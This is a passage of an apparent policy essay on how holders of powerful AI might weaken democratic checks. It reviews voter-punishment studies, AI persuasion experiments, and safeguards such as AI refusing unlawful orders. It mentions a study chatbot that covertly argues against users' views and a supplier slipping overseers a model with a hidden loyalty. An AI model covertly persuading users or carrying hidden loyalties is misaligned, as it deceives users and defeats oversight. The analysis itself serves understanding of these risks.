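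The historical record is also somewhat reassuring. Bermeo counts five cases in the 1990s of elected leaders who suspended the constitution to take more power, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. The chance that a military coup or similar plot would topple a democratic government fell nearly to zero in the early 2000s, before rising slightly. But those coups required people to cooperate, which Davidson and colleagues expect to change.

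Later work has mostly looked for ways to keep some capacity for refusal. Forethought's plan, for example, would split a model's encrypted weights among several states. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, because agents loyal only to their principals would be very effective at helping them break the law.

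### Leaders who weaken courts and elections legally

A government with powerful AI may not need a coup to disable these channels. Bermeo finds that elected leaders now more often weaken the checks on their power one at a time, a process called executive aggrandizement. They do this through referendums, new laws and friendly majorities in the legislature, so they can claim a democratic mandate for each change.

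Turkey is a clear case. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election decisively and increased its share of the vote in 2007 and 2011. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, which let the president name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. The 2014 law behind the removal of the judges gave the justice minister power over the council that appoints and disciplines them. Another law let the intelligence agency collect data from any organisation without a judge's permission. Such a law would be far more useful to a government whose AI could read everything the agency collected.

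Opponents struggle to respond because changes to electoral districts or judicial councils are too technical to provoke large protests. Judges and journalists who object can look like special interests defending their privileges. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied sixteen countries and similarly concluded that small steps divide and disorient the opposition. They also blame political polarisation and leaders' control of the legislature.

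Bermeo was fairly hopeful that voters could reverse these changes as long as elections remained competitive, and gave Ecuador and Venezuela as examples. Events have since supported this hope in Ecuador but not in Venezuela. Ecuador's voters restored presidential term limits in 2018, the year after President Rafael Correa left office. In Venezuela, the opposition had won the legislature in December 2015, but a Supreme Court loyal to the president blocked its laws, and in 2017 the government created a rival assembly that took over its powers.

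### How many voters punish undemocratic behaviour

Leaders would have more reason to leave courts and elections alone if voters punished them for interfering. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether voters would do so, using a 2018 survey of 1,691 American voters. Each respondent made 16 choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature, who differed in party, policies and personal background. In some pairs, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, for example that a governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party appointed.

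Across 21,604 choices, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 11.7 percentage points of the vote. The loss was only 3.5 points in pairings that resembled real elections, where candidates' policies usually match their party. Voters punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more heavily than undemocratic positions.

Party loyalty explains much of this leniency. When neither candidate was undemocratic, 63.1% of respondents supported their own party's candidate over the other party's. When their own candidate was undemocratic, 54.8% still did, so only about one supporter in eight switched. Voters with moderate policy views punished undemocratic behaviour about four times as heavily as those who strongly preferred one candidate's policies.

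In an earlier survey, most respondents had recognised such positions as undemocratic, so ignorance was not the problem. For the deterrence condition, discovery was certain but punishment was still unlikely.

Graham and Svolik found the same pattern in a real election. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special election for the House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare those votes with the ones cast on election day. Gianforte won, and only politically moderate precincts punished him for the assault.

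A penalty of 3.5 points could still decide a close election. In a two-candidate race, the lost votes go to the rival, so the margin changes by 7 points. George W. Bush won the 2004 US presidential election by 2.4 points. Voters could therefore deter a leader who expected a close and fair election, but not one with a safe majority or control over the count. The experiment measured only votes, and people can also oppose a leader through protests and strikes.

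### Can AI talk voters round?

An AI holder might use its systems to change voters' minds without changing the election rules. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

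| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's advantage over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people were poor at spotting the false ones.

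In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. AI was also persuasive in other experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

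When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, however, AI's effect on their political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

All of these people had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to what an AI holder could do in secret. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

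Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. A chatbot has few chances to argue about a policy that its user seldom mentions, so Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy.

That seems right for elections in general. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no sign that AI's success in studies has carried over to real politics. A very popular chatbot could still matter in a close race, because moving 1 point of the vote from one side to the other would change the margin by 2 points. But this assumes that nearly every voter used the chatbot and voted on the policy in question. Staff or researchers could also find the chatbot's instructions and expose the holder.

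Disclosure could help protect voters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded on all 60 British policy issues it examined if they were first told that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and shown its exact instructions. A simple label had little effect. However, an AI holder that wanted to mislead voters would show them the chatbot's instructions only if forced to, and a government that holds the AI is unlikely to force itself.

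Persuasion may be more dangerous when the audience is small. An AI holder that wanted to avoid punishment might need to convince only a few auditors, trustees or legislators, whose jobs would require them to read its evidence. None of these experiments tested persuasion on such people.

### What each holder could disable

| Holder | Easiest to disable | Hardest to disable | Who would notice first |
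|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Legislative oversight, through secrecy | Foreign control of chips | Officials, suppliers and judges |
| Company | Shareholder votes | The courts and police of its home state | Staff, auditors and cloud suppliers |
| International body | Members' control of its budget, once it earns its own income | The physical power of the state that hosts its data centres | Member governments |

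A government can disable the most channels, because it can classify information, appoint judges, change laws and leave treaties. Classifying information is the quickest, since it needs no vote. Packing courts takes years and happens in public, but people might still be unable to stop it, as in Turkey.

A company can limit its shareholders' power by giving its founders control before it sells shares to the public. The end of Rule 14a-8 would weaken shareholders further. But a company cannot repeal a law or command the police, so to escape legal punishment it would need a government that was on its side or depended on it.

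A government and a company acting together would therefore be harder to hold to account than either alone. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, for instance, voters would probably have heard nothing about them.

An international body has fewer channels to disable, since it answers to no voters and usually to no national courts. Member governments would notice an abuse if they had staff inside the project. But the most powerful member might be committing the abuse and have enough votes to block a penalty. People outside the member governments might never find out.

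### Safeguards and their weaknesses

One proposal is to keep advanced AI in the hands of several independent holders, so that none can overpower the rest. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* for a version modelled on federalism and the separation of powers, which would divide authority among the public, the state, companies and AI systems so that each checks the others. Having several holders would make exclusive access less likely, and rivals have the expertise to spot one another's abuses.

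The main weakness of having several holders is that the same government may have power over all of them. The leading American companies are all subject to the same laws, including the one that officials threatened to use against Anthropic. Having more holders also gives more people the chance to misuse a dangerous system.

Another safeguard is to give legislatures, courts and auditors AI comparable to the holder's. A legislative committee with a few dozen staff could then search millions of documents, and a judge could test an agency's technical claims without relying on the agency's experts. This would raise the chance of discovery more cheaply than hiring thousands of investigators.

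But the overseers would have to get their AI from the companies they were overseeing, or from those companies' rivals. A supplier could give them an older model, or one with a hidden loyalty. Buying models from several suppliers and comparing the models' answers would help, as would auditors with full access to the models. Neither would protect overseers from a holder that keeps its best system secret.

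AI that refuses unlawful orders would replace some of the restraint that soldiers and officials provide today. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, adopted this idea in January 2026. It directs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

Whoever trains the model can also train a version without that restraint, and Anthropic says its constitution does not cover some of its specialised models. Outsiders would need to check which version a government or company was running. Even an AI system that always obeyed the law would have helped the leaders do much of what Bermeo describes, because they changed the law first. A system that judged legitimacy for itself might refuse lawful orders from an elected government, which was close to the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic.

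Governments and companies could also agree on rules before anyone has a decisive AI capability, such as who can authorise a military AI system, what it must refuse to do and who receives its logs. Agreement should be easier while nobody knows who will lead, because each party may later need the rules to protect it from whoever does.

A strong enough holder can amend or ignore early rules. A two-thirds majority of the legislature could amend Ecuador's 2008 constitution. Correa's party won 73% of the seats in 2013, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish the limit on presidential terms. Rules that were harder to amend would have slowed this down, but they would also have been harder to correct, and rules about AI that does not exist yet are quite likely to need correcting.
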